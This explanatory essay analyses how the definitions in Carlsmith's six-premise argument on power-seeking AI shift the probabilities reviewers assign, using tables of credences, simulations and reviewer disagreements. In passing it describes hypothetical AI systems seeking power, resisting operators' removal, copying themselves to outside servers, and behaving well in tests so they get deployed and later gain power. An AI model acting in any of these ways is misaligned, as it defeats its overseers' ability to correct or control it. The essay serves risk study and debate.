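# How the definitions of AI risk premises shift the probabilities assigned to them

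## The six premises and where each line is drawn

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent loss of control over the future could also qualify. Since at least 2008, writers on artificial intelligence have worried that advanced AI might cause such a catastrophe. They argue, roughly, that power in the form of money, computing resources or freedom from being switched off is useful for almost any goal. An AI system that plans well, understands the world and has the wrong goals would therefore have a reason to seek it. If the system were capable enough, people might not be able to take that power back.

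*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) breaks the argument for that risk into six premises and gives each a probability, so that critics can identify which ones they dispute. Multiplied together, the probabilities give about a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. But the premises rely on terms such as "aligned", "deployed" and "high-impact", and the probabilities a reader should assign depend on how they define those terms, even if their expectations about the future stay the same.

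### The argument and its numbers

Every premise concerns the period up to 2070. The premises refer to APS systems, Carlsmith's label for AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. The right-hand column shows the running product of the credences.

| Premise | Claim | Credence, given all earlier premises | Chance that every premise so far is true |
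| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways if deployed are much harder to develop than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| High-Impact Failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
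| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The credences are conditional. A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true, and P(B | A) stands for the probability of B given A. The chance that A and B are both true is P(A) × P(B | A). For six claims the same rule gives:

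P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)

The 65 percent beside High-Impact Failures estimates how likely AI is to cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 if people can build APS systems, have strong incentives to build them, and find aligned ones much harder to make. Without assuming those three premises, the probability that all of the first four are true is about 14 percent. A reader who put 14 percent in the fourth row would discount for the first three premises twice and get a total near 1 percent instead of 5.

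Carlsmith warns that people may fail to imagine fully what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true, and may therefore treat the premises as less correlated than they are. In an appendix, he drops Incentives as a separate premise and gives Alignment Difficulty 35 percent when he supposes only Timelines, compared with 40 percent when he also supposes strong incentives. He gives the lower figure because a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive to deploy without such incentives. The two figures imply that he would give Alignment Difficulty about 15 percent in a world without strong incentives, since 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 15 = 35.

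David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* restates the premises as unconditional claims, and notes that Carlsmith conditions each one on those before it. The change does not affect whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But multiplying the unconditional probabilities would give the probability that all the premises are true only if the premises were independent of one another, and they plainly are not.

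All of these figures are uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind. In a March 2022 talk, he said he had become more worried, especially about the premises from Incentives to Disempowerment, but had not settled on new numbers. In May, he added a note to the report that raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Raising the credence in each of those four premises by a little under a fifth, to 94, 47, 77 and 47 percent, brings the total to about 10 percent.

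### What the terms cover

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Carlsmith set this bar low on purpose, so some systems above it might pose little threat. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans toward an objective, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that the model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the game, so it has no strategic awareness.

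Carlsmith reserves the word "misaligned" for unintended behavior that comes from problems with a system's objectives. An employee who cleverly steals from the company is the human counterpart of a misaligned system, whereas one who gives a bad presentation is just incompetent. Misaligned behavior need not involve seeking power. In Carlsmith's example, an AI that runs an electrical grid supplies town A during certain storms while leaving town B dark. This is misaligned and harmful, but the system isn't seeking power. If it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted its operators' attempts to remove it from the grid, that would be misaligned power-seeking ("PS" in his terminology).

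He then defines two standards. A system is fully PS-aligned if it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input compatible with the physics of our universe, and practically PS-aligned if it does not do so on any input it will in fact receive. An input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, so directly editing its internal parameters does not count. Full PS-alignment guarantees practical PS-alignment, but not vice versa. The premises use only the practical standard.

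A system is deployed when it moves from development and testing to a position of real-world influence, including influence through people who follow its instructions. Carlsmith grants that this change is often gradual but treats it as a single point for simplicity. "High-impact" means more than a trillion 2021 dollars of total damage across all misaligned systems, a figure he marks as approximate with the word "say".

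Disempowerment must be permanent and cover nearly everyone, but it can come from one AI system or many. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, whose fate depends on humans although no single human rules the world. He also describes futures in which people share power with AI systems that they cannot remove from power, or could remove only with unacceptable losses. Disempowerment seems false in these futures, since humans would keep some power. But he doubts that such an arrangement would be stable, and a reader who expects it to collapse might well count it as disempowerment still in progress.

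### Alignment that depends on how people use the system

Suppose two firms run identical copies of one AI system. The first firm gives its copy a narrow task, no internet connection and constant monitoring, while the second gives its copy a bank account and access to the open web. If the system would grab power when it saw a good opportunity, and only the second copy ever meets one, then the first copy is practically PS-aligned and the second is not, even though both have the same objectives.

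This result follows from the way Carlsmith sets up the problem. Designers have to give a system objectives that cause no misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs, X, and they and other decision-makers have to keep the system's inputs inside X. The wider X is, the less they have to restrict the inputs, and with full PS-alignment they don't have to restrict them at all. Carlsmith also discusses limiting a system's capabilities, such as by building specialized systems or preventing a system from improving itself. He also discusses controlling its circumstances, including the options open to it and the penalties it expects if caught misbehaving.

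This argument counts monitoring and restricted access toward practical PS-alignment, though many people would classify them as careful deployment. Confidence in these measures is therefore a reason to assign a lower probability to Alignment Difficulty.

The choice of standard substantially affects the probability. Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult, but gives Alignment Difficulty only 40 percent. He finds the practical standard much harder to reason about in the abstract, because it depends on how a system's capabilities, objectives and circumstances interact. Someone who shared all his technical views but took "aligned" to describe a system's motives could reasonably answer well above 40 percent. Readers could easily take it that way from the abstract of his report, where the premise contrasts "aligned" with "misaligned" systems and doesn't mention inputs.

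The premise is also harder to judge for systems that nobody has released. Carlsmith notes that practical alignment is relative to a set of inputs, and an unreleased system has no deployment inputs yet, so the premise has to cover systems that would be practically PS-aligned "if deployed". Before judging whether alignment is hard, a reader therefore has to assume who would use the system, with what tools, under whose supervision and for how many years. Those terms are themselves part of a decision about deployment.

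### Two premises share the decision to deploy

Alignment Difficulty is the premise that building a practically PS-aligned system is harder than building a misaligned one that is, in Carlsmith's words, "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". The premise can therefore fail either because alignment turns out to be manageable or because misaligned systems are so visibly flawed that nobody wants them. As an example of the second case, Carlsmith's 2022 talk describes a cleaning robot that kills the cat of every customer who buys one. The maker would recall it, or would notice the problem before selling any.

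So Alignment Difficulty covers the temptation to deploy, while High-Impact Failures covers deployment itself. High-Impact Failures also requires that deployed systems meet inputs on which they seek power, but this adds nothing for practically PS-misaligned systems, which meet such inputs by definition. The premise therefore adds only two conditions, that developers build and release such systems and that the damage exceeds a trillion dollars. Carlsmith gives a single probability of 65 percent for both together. That could mean a 95 percent chance of release and a 68 percent chance of damage on that scale after release, or 70 percent and 93 percent, so people who agree on 65 percent may disagree sharply about how likely each condition is.

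Carlsmith's reasons for the two credences also overlap. In explaining the 40 percent for Alignment Difficulty, he mentions regulation, liability, public backlash and fear of personal harm, all of which make a doubtful system less attractive to deploy. He weighs these against competition between developers and differences in how cautious they are. In explaining the 65 percent for High-Impact Failures, he again weighs market pressure, regulation and self-interest against competition and uneven caution.

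A consideration can be used twice, as long as the second use counts only the effect it still has in a world where it has not already removed the temptation. This condition is easy to forget. A reader might give both premises 80 percent before considering regulation, for a joint probability of 64 percent, and believe that regulation halves the joint probability. Lowering only Alignment Difficulty to 40 percent gives the 32 percent this reader intends, while lowering both premises to 40 percent gives 16 percent, which is half the intended figure because the effect of regulation has been counted twice.

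The same event can count against different premises, depending on why it happened. Suppose testers discover a new system trying to copy itself to outside servers, and the company shelves it. If the discovery made the system unattractive to deploy, the episode is evidence against Alignment Difficulty. If the system still promised large profits and the board held back out of caution, Alignment Difficulty may well be true, and the episode counts against High-Impact Failures. An outsider couldn't tell these cases apart from the press release. Carlsmith writes of systems that are tempting "to some at least", so a single reckless developer might be enough for a system to count as tempting, even after all the careful developers have lost interest.

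Carlsmith words the premises differently in the report's introduction and in its closing section on probabilities. For Alignment Difficulty, most of the change is shorthand, because the closing section uses defined terms for the two kinds of system that the introduction describes at length. But in the closing section he adds that the misaligned systems count "even if relevant decision-makers don't know this". The word "anyway" in the introduction can suggest people who see the problem and go ahead regardless. The added words make clear that the premise also covers systems whose flaws nobody has noticed, including any that behave well in tests in order to get deployed. Carlsmith plainly had both known and unnoticed flaws in mind, since he discusses deception at length. A reader who relied on the introduction alone could still leave out the deceptive systems, and would then have a reason to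 assign a lower probability.

The Incentives premise covers incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems in the introduction, but only incentives to build them in the closing section. On the narrower wording, incentives to deploy must be counted entirely under Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures. Yet when Carlsmith explains his 65 percent for High-Impact Failures, he cites the incentives in the Incentives premise as a reason to expect people to deploy these systems.

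### Chapters that do not match the premises

The report's chapters on alignment, deployment and correction match only loosely with the premises Alignment Difficulty, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment. Alignment Difficulty depends partly on whether a misaligned system looks attractive, but much of the material on that question is in the deployment chapter. At the end of that chapter, Carlsmith finds it plausible that some misaligned power-seeking will occur in the real world, on whatever scale. None of the six premises makes that claim, so the report gives no separate credence for it. The nearest premise, High-Impact Failures, requires damage on the scale of a trillion dollars or more.

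Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing that a system is seeking power and preventing it from getting any. His examples range from a lab shutting down an AI that tried to open a Bitcoin wallet to the much harder job of removing a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. The amount of damage done before the correction determines which premise it affects. Correction after ten million dollars of damage helps keep High-Impact Failures false. If it comes after two trillion, High-Impact Failures is true and the correction counts against Disempowerment.

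Warning shots, in which comparatively weak systems seek power and people catch and correct them, also fall on both sides of the same line. Carlsmith treats them in the chapter on correction, but they are also his first reason for doubting High-Impact Failures. He expects a good number of them before any trillion-dollar failure, so that premise would be true only if the world had responded badly to them. They could also affect Alignment Difficulty if early failures led to better techniques or discouraged buyers. Somebody who is hopeful about warning shots can therefore assign a lower probability to any of three premises, and two equally hopeful people may choose different ones.

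Carlsmith did not think he had stated the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. He encouraged others to attempt more precise versions, but warned that too much precision could shrink the set of scenarios the argument covers. He added in a footnote that "people disagreeing about specific premises may not have the same thing in mind". He thought one person working alone could at least keep the same interpretation across all the premises. He considered the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 less ambiguous than the premises leading to it.

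## What changes and what stays fixed when a line is moved

Moving the boundary between two premises changes the credence assigned to each. If a person's credences are consistent, the total probability of catastrophe stays the same as long as the premises together still describe the same catastrophes.

To see why, imagine a list of every way the years up to 2070 could go, with a probability for each entry and a sum of 100 percent. Timelines is true in some of these futures, which make up group 1. On Carlsmith's numbers, their combined probability is 65 percent. Group 2 consists of the futures in group 1 where Incentives is true as well, and has a probability of 52 percent. Each further premise removes some futures, and the 5.1 percent that remain after the last one are group 6. A person's credence in a premise is the probability of its group divided by the probability of the group before it.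 For Alignment Difficulty, that is 20.8 divided by 52, or 40 percent. The product of the six credences is then:

P(group 1) × P(group 2) / P(group 1) × P(group 3) / P(group 2) × … × P(group 6) / P(group 5) = P(group 6)

The probabilities of groups 1 to 5 each appear once as a multiplier and once as a divisor, so they cancel. Moving the boundaries between the premises changes which futures belong to the middle groups, but if group 6 still contains the same futures, its probability stays the same.

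The High-Impact Failures premise covers both the release of misaligned systems and damage of over a trillion dollars, but release could instead be part of Alignment Difficulty. Suppose a person assigns a probability of 80 percent to release and, given release, 81.25 percent to damage on that scale. (These figures are invented, but they multiply to Carlsmith's 65 percent.) The person then decides that a flawed system that is never released shouldn't count as an alignment problem, and moves release into Alignment Difficulty. That premise drops from 40 to 32 percent (0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32), and High-Impact Failures rises from 65 to 81.25 percent because it is now conditional on release. The two still multiply to 26 percent.

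A condition can also move from an earlier premise to a later one. Alignment Difficulty requires misaligned systems to look attractive to deploy. Its 40 percent might be the product of a 50 percent chance that alignment is hard and an 80 percent chance that, if it is, some misaligned systems look attractive. Moving the attractiveness condition into High-Impact Failures gives 50 percent for Alignment Difficulty and 52 percent for High-Impact Failures.

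| Where the conditions go | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original premises | 40% | 65% | 26% |
| Release moves into Alignment Difficulty | 32% | 81.25% | 26% |
| Attractiveness moves into High-Impact Failures | 50% | 52% | 26% |

With the other four premises unchanged, all three versions give a total of 5.1 percent. Disempowerment stays at 40 percent because the same futures have a trillion dollars of damage in every version. Moving a condition between adjacent premises affects only those two. Moving one from Disempowerment back to Alignment Difficulty would also change High-Impact Failures, which lies between them.

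One person could report 32, 40 or 50 percent for Alignment Difficulty, depending on how the premise is defined, without changing their mind about anything. Two people might therefore agree completely while giving 32 and 50 percent, or disagree while both giving 40. Their total probabilities of catastrophe are a better guide to whether they disagree, if they have the same catastrophes in mind.

### Why totals move in practice

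Moving a line may change which catastrophes the argument counts. Suppose someone raises the damage threshold for High-Impact Failures from one trillion dollars to ten trillion. If every takeover would cause at least that much damage, the total stays the same. High-Impact Failures might fall to 52 percent, but Disempowerment would then rise to 50 percent, and their product would still be 26 percent. Suppose instead that a tenth of the catastrophic futures involve a quiet takeover that never does ten trillion dollars of damage. Those futures no longer count as High-Impact Failures, so Disempowerment rises only to 45 percent and the total drops from 5.1 to 4.6 percent. The person still thinks catastrophe is just as likely, but the premises no longer cover every way it could happen.

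Other changes in the total come from mistakes. A person who moves release into Alignment Difficulty has to raise High-Impact Failures from 65 to 81.25 percent. If they leave it at 65, they count twice the chance that nobody releases the system, and the total falls to 4.1 percent. A person who moves attractiveness out of Alignment Difficulty and into High-Impact Failures has to lower High-Impact Failures to 52 percent. If they leave it at 65, the total rises to 6.4 percent, because the chance that the systems look too bad to deploy is no longer counted.

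Causes that affect several premises at once are harder to keep track of. Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023), in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, turned the six premises into an interactive model, and a comment beneath the article describes a workshop on it. The participants took Alignment Difficulty to mean that at least one APS system somewhere is misaligned, and that any given deployed system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. Some systems could still be aligned, so High-Impact Failures has to cover worlds where people already use aligned systems for defense, as well as worlds where every system is misaligned. It also has to cover worlds that have responded strongly to earlier warnings and worlds where a misaligned system improves too fast for anyone to respond. According to the comment, weighing all of these makes it hard to reach an overall answer for High-Impact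 Failures and Disempowerment.

The mix of worlds also changes from one premise to the next. In the invented example below, half the worlds where Alignment Difficulty is true contain aligned defenders, which make both later premises less likely.

| | Worlds with aligned defenders | Worlds without them | All worlds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share if Alignment Difficulty is true | 50% | 50% | 100% |
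| Chance of High-Impact Failures | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Share if High-Impact Failures is also true | 38% | 62% | 100% |
| Chance of Disempowerment | 20% | 52.5% | 40% |

A trillion-dollar failure is evidence that the world had no good defenders. Someone who accounts for this gives Disempowerment 40 percent, for a total of 5.1 percent. Someone who still imagines an even split between worlds with and without good defenders gives it 36 percent, for a total of 4.7 percent. This mistake is a small example of the failure of imagination that Carlsmith warns about. The gap would widen if the defenders made more of a difference.

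Some people have no settled view of the futures and answer 50 percent whenever they don't know. Six such answers multiply to 1.6 percent. If the same premises were merged into three and each again got 50 percent, the total would be 12.5 percent. The cancellation doesn't apply here, because the answers don't come from a single set of probabilities over futures. Critics who speak of a "multiple stage fallacy" suspect that this kind of answering is part of why long lists of premises produce low totals.

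*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, treats the risk from AI as a series of layers. In a commentary on it, *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) criticizes "linear" models of risk and argues that, for someone who is indifferent between the possibilities, the relationships between the layers make catastrophe more probable than it first seems. For example, if two safeguards each have a 50 percent chance of failing and fail independently, both fail 25 percent of the time. But if the second always fails when the first does, both fail 50 percent of the time. A person therefore has to know how the safeguards are connected before multiplying their chances of failure.

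### The same argument with three premises

In the appendix to his report, Carlsmith himself restates the argument with three premises instead of six. Timelines stays at 65 percent, and he gives Alignment Difficulty 35 percent when Incentives is left out. He gives 20 percent to the last premise, which combines High-Impact Failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe into the claim that deployed misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that constitutes an existential catastrophe. The product is 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or about 4.6 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for the six premises.

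Taken literally, the two totals are inconsistent. In any future where all six premises are true, these three are true too. The shorter version doesn't require strong incentives, so it also counts catastrophes that happen without them. Its total should be at least as high as the longer version's, but it is about half a percentage point lower.

The mismatch is in the last premise. In the three-premise version, the probability that Timelines and Alignment Difficulty are both true is 22.75 percent (0.65 × 0.35). In the six-premise version, 20.8 points of this fall in worlds with strong incentives (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40), which leaves 1.95 points in worlds without them. The last three of the six premises give a 24.7 percent chance of catastrophe in the worlds with strong incentives (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95), so catastrophe in those worlds has a probability of 5.1 percent (0.208 × 0.247). Even if catastrophe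 never happened in the other worlds, the credence in the last premise of the three-premise version would have to be 5.1 / 22.75, or just under 23 percent. If catastrophe were equally likely in both kinds of world, the credence would have to be 24.7 percent.

All of his credences are multiples of five, though, and raising the last premise from 20 to 25 percent would have given a total of 5.7 percent. That single step would add more than a percentage point, about twice the discrepancy. Carlsmith rounds both totals to about 5 percent. Elsewhere he says he would probably add a point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises, and that small differences are "in the noise anyway". The half-point gap is too small to show that the number of premises influenced him. If anything, it counts against the suspicion that longer lists produce lower totals, since his shorter list gave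 the lower total.

The appendix also turns both versions around, so that each premise says things will go well. In the three-premise version, he gives 35 percent to APS systems not becoming feasible, 65 percent to alignment not being much harder if they do, and 80 percent to the absence of catastrophe if it is. These probabilities can't simply be multiplied, because humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if any one of the claims is true. Each claim contributes its own share:

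0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) = 0.9545

This is exactly 1 minus 0.0455. The longer positive version also matches its negative counterpart exactly, because every credence in it is 100 percent minus the original one. Positive wording might make another person more hopeful, but Carlsmith had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across all the versions. He also writes that he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and doubts that the exercise does much to prevent bias. Giving each version to different people who had not seen the others would be a better test.

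Unlike the single total, the positive version shows how the chance of avoiding catastrophe divides according to which premise fails first. This division depends on where the lines between premises are. The right-hand column below shows how it changes when release moves into Alignment Difficulty, as in the earlier example.

| First premise to fail | Original premises | Release counted under Alignment Difficulty |
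| --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Incentives | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 31.2% | 35.4% |
| High-Impact Failures | 7.3% | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Catastrophe | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Total chance of avoiding this catastrophe | 94.9% | 94.9% |

A foundation that wanted to know how much safety comes from High-Impact Failures being false would read 7.3 percent in one column and 3.1 percent in the other. The figures differ only because cases in which developers decline to release a dangerous system are counted one row higher in the second column. Readers can safely compare the total across versions, but not a ranking of where the protection comes from, unless the ranking also states what each row contains.

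### How far the credences can stretch

The tests behind Carlsmith's range of about 1 to 40 percent changed the probability assigned to each premise but not its wording. Credences don't have to be extreme to produce a range that wide, since six of 46 percent multiply to just under 1 percent and six of 86 percent multiply to 40 percent. Moving a line correctly doesn't change the overall probability, and the errors worked through above changed it by about a percentage point. Ordinary uncertainty about the premises can change it by much more.

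Carlsmith also built a rough simulation that drew a value for each premise from a range between low and high. This narrowed the spread of totals, because a very low or very high total requires six values that are nearly all low or nearly all high. If the draws are independent, the chance that all six come from the lowest tenth of their ranges is one in a million. He notes that sampling misses certain correlations. Someone who was too optimistic about alignment may well have been too optimistic about deployment and correction too, which would make extreme totals more likely than in the simulation.

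### Simulations that use many people's credences

The interactive model by Martin and colleagues has a slider for each of the six premises and shows the running product below. Users can enter their own credences or load those of the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he wrote it. The article gives 9.15 percent as the median among the reviewers and describes the variation between them as dramatic.

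To represent this variation, the model replaces each single credence with a curve. It converts the reviewers' probabilities for a premise into odds, takes the logarithm, and fits a bell curve to the results, which keeps every simulated probability between 0 and 100 percent. Each curve is centered on the reviewers' median answer, and its width matches the spread of their answers. The software then multiplies the simulated probabilities for all six premises. In one plot, half of the products are below 1 percent and a tenth are above 15 percent.

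Martin and colleagues interpret this as a 50 percent probability that an expert would put the risk below 1 percent. That is surprising because the median among the actual reviewers is about nine times as high. Much of the difference can come from multiplying the premises' probabilities. A premise at 50 percent has odds of 1 to 1. Making the odds nine times higher raises it to 90 percent, and making them nine times lower reduces it to 10 percent. These are equal steps on the logarithmic scale, but the first multiplies the total by 1.8 and the second divides it by five. With six premises, a typical draw includes some low values, and high values for the other premises can't make up for them.

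The average total, however, doesn't change if the premise is equally likely to be at 90 or 10 percent, because the premise's average is still 50 percent. Suppose a researcher could find out for certain whether each premise is true. Beforehand, there is a 95 percent chance of learning that catastrophe won't happen and a 5 percent chance of learning that it will. The median result is a risk of zero, but the average is 5 percent, and anyone who had to bet beforehand should still bet at 5 percent.

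A fall in the median doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to lower the probability they act on, and for decisions Martin and colleagues suggest using the mean of the curve. This matters for the claim that taking uncertainty seriously makes AI look safer. They mention an earlier forum essay, based on a similar method, in which the estimated risk fell when its author added uncertainty to each of the six credences, and they write that readers can explore the same effect in their model.

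Even the mean can fall, because the model holds the median of each premise fixed while the spread grows. A premise with a median of 95 percent has far more room below that figure than above it, so a wider curve has a lower mean. A premise at 40 percent has more room above, so its mean rises. With a wide enough spread, every mean approaches 50 percent, and the mean total approaches 1.6 percent if the draws are independent. If the model held the means fixed instead, the mean total for independent draws would be the same at any width. People can also reasonably disagree about whether a simple mean is the right way to combine several experts' rival estimates of one risk. In both cases, the result depends on a statistical choice unrelated to AI.

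The simulated totals also depend on whether the draws for different premises are correlated. If an optimist gives 20 percent to each of three premises and a pessimist gives 80 percent to each, their totals are 0.8 and 51.2 percent, which average 26 percent. A simulation that picks one of the two people at random for each premise will mostly produce mixtures that neither person holds, such as pessimism about alignment combined with optimism about deployment. The average across all draws is 12.5 percent, and half of the draws come out at 3.2 percent or less.

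The same example shows that the cancellation described at the start of this section holds for one consistent person but not for a group. Averaging the two people's credences premise by premise gives 50 percent for each premise, and the product is again 12.5 percent. If the three premises were merged into one, the average would be 26 percent, about double, although neither person had changed their mind.

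### What fixed premises leave out of a simulation

A simulation treats all disagreement about a premise as disagreement about the world, even when reviewers have only defined the premise differently, and running more draws doesn't fix this. Imagine three reviewers who hold identical views but draw the line between Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures in the three ways shown earlier. They report 32, 40 and 50 percent for the first premise and 81.25, 65 and 52 percent for the second. Each of them gets 26 percent for the pair and 5.1 percent overall. A simulation that draws the two premises separately will sometimes combine 32 percent with 52, for a total of 3.3 percent, and sometimes 50 percent with 81.25, for a total of 8 percent, so it will show a spread of opinion among reviewers who agree completely.

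Real reviewers differ in their views as well as their definitions, so some of the spread in the model must be genuine. But a modeler can't tell how much from a reviewer's six numbers. Keeping each person's numbers together would remove the false spread in this example, but the modeler still wouldn't know what that person would have answered with the line elsewhere.

The number of premises affects the result too. Suppose a premise is equally likely to be at 10, 25 or 50 percent, with a middle value of 25. Now suppose it is split into two independent premises, each equally likely to be at 25, 50 or 75 percent. The middle values still multiply to 25 percent, and each premise is spread as widely as before on the odds scale. But the nine possible products have a median of 18.75 percent, a quarter lower than before. To prevent this drop, the modeler would need to know how the uncertainty about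 the original premise divides between the two new ones and how strongly the two are correlated, but the original estimates don't include this information.

The workshop participants wanted to change how the premises are divided, which the model holds fixed. Several of them suggested splitting Alignment Difficulty into the likelihood of building misaligned APS systems and the difficulty of creating aligned ones, so that people could see how each affects decisions to deploy. They also thought the premises didn't make clear enough how detecting misalignment would change those decisions. The split wouldn't change the total for a consistent person who counts the same futures. The participants' own totals might still have changed, but adjusting the model's sliders can't show whether they would have.

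Martin and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think the framing of Carlsmith's report biases estimates up or down. To partly correct for errors in any detailed model, they let users mix its result with "outside view" arguments, such as comparisons with past technologies, and choose how much weight each gets. The workshop participants recommended giving these arguments more weight than the default setting did, and suggested equal weight. Mixing in these arguments can pull an estimate toward a more general view of the risk, but it doesn't identify which premise, if any, was badly defined.

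The model's table of reviewers also shows no total for a few of them, because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith had divided the problem. These reviewers may have had the most to say about where the lines should go, but the model can't include their views without their numbers.

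## How twelve reviewers read the same premises

The people whose credences went into that simulation also explained their numbers in writing. Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review Carlsmith's draft, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021) links to the twelve reviews that their writers agreed to publish. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to release it in this format. Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023, so the credences may reflect different stages of AI progress.

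Reviewers answered a form, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which summarizes each chapter and asks whether its argument is persuasive and roughly how probable each premise is. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, sent free-form comments instead. The form defines probabilities precisely. Giving an event less than 10 percent means preferring to win $10,000 if a ten-sided die shows 1 rather than if the event happens. But the form describes the premises themselves as "imprecisely operationalized claims" and asks only for a loose sense of the reviewer's view.

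Reviewers had read the report before they answered, so they knew Carlsmith's numbers. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) noted that Carlsmith gives Incentives 80 percent and said this seemed right to him. Four of the eleven reviewers who gave a figure for that premise chose exactly 80, which is weak evidence that they reached it independently. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who is not among the twelve, filled in the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. In the Alignment Newsletter (2021), he reports a total of 3 percent, which he raised to about 4 after deciding he had set High-Impact Failures too low.

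The table below gives the twelve reviewers' credences, with Carlsmith's for comparison. The "Product" column shows the product of each person's credences, and the last column shows the total they stated.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
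| Soares | 85% | – | 95%, given only Timelines | 95% for the last three premises together | – | – | 77% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
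| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | well below 1% | well below 0.1% | – | under 0.001% |
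| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The highest of the twelve reviewers' stated totals is nearly four million times the lowest. The median total is about 2.8 percent, but multiplying together the median credences for each premise gives about 9 percent. Martin and colleagues may have used the second method to calculate the reviewers' median of 9.15 percent. If so, that figure doesn't represent a typical reviewer's total, and Martin and colleagues' simulated median of under 1 percent is less surprising than it looked.

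### Disagreements about the world

Some of the largest disagreements would remain however the premises were defined. Soares and Aschenbrenner both argue from the Covid pandemic and reach opposite conclusions. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares calls the pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot and bets that society will not even stop gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. He expects people to fail to act on AI warning shots in the same way. Aschenbrenner points out that regulators suspended a vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a new variant was spreading, and that no country ran human challenge trials in 2020. He concludes that society is too cautious about new technology and would take extraordinary steps to shut down an AI system that went wrong.

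Carlsmith answered Aschenbrenner with the example of gain-of-function research, and Soares with Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that provoked strong reactions. He thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international coordination. Soares agreed that it might, but thought such an attack unlikely because few systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this point and considered revising his credence in Disempowerment to reflect a closer link with trillion-dollar damage.

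Garfinkel also bases his 15 percent for Alignment Difficulty mainly on a claim about the world. He doubts that training which consistently penalizes violence and coercion would accidentally produce an AI system capable of conquering the world. He thinks the system would probably make clumsy attempts first, which people would notice and punish. He asks whether an AI system that kills everyone is more like a plane that crashes, which engineers have to work hard to prevent, or a pair of trousers that explodes, which no normal way of making trousers would produce. Carlsmith replied that he was less worried about people rewarding visibly bad behavior than about a system behaving well in order to gain power later. Training would then reward the good behavior and strengthen the motive behind it.

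Thorstad's total is so low mainly because he gave Alignment Difficulty 0.1 percent, 400 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate, and Disempowerment 0.5 percent, 80 times lower. He asked for a stronger argument that AI systems would tend to seek power, and doubted that disempowerment would be permanent. He also asked for clearer definitions, but even if he had given Alignment Difficulty 40 percent like Carlsmith, his total would have been below 0.01 percent.

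### Which systems count

Thorstad and Lifland both asked what strategic awareness requires, and Thorstad asked the same about agentic planning. Anonymous 2 was hesitant about the whole definition of an APS system. The answers affect every premise, because every premise concerns APS systems.

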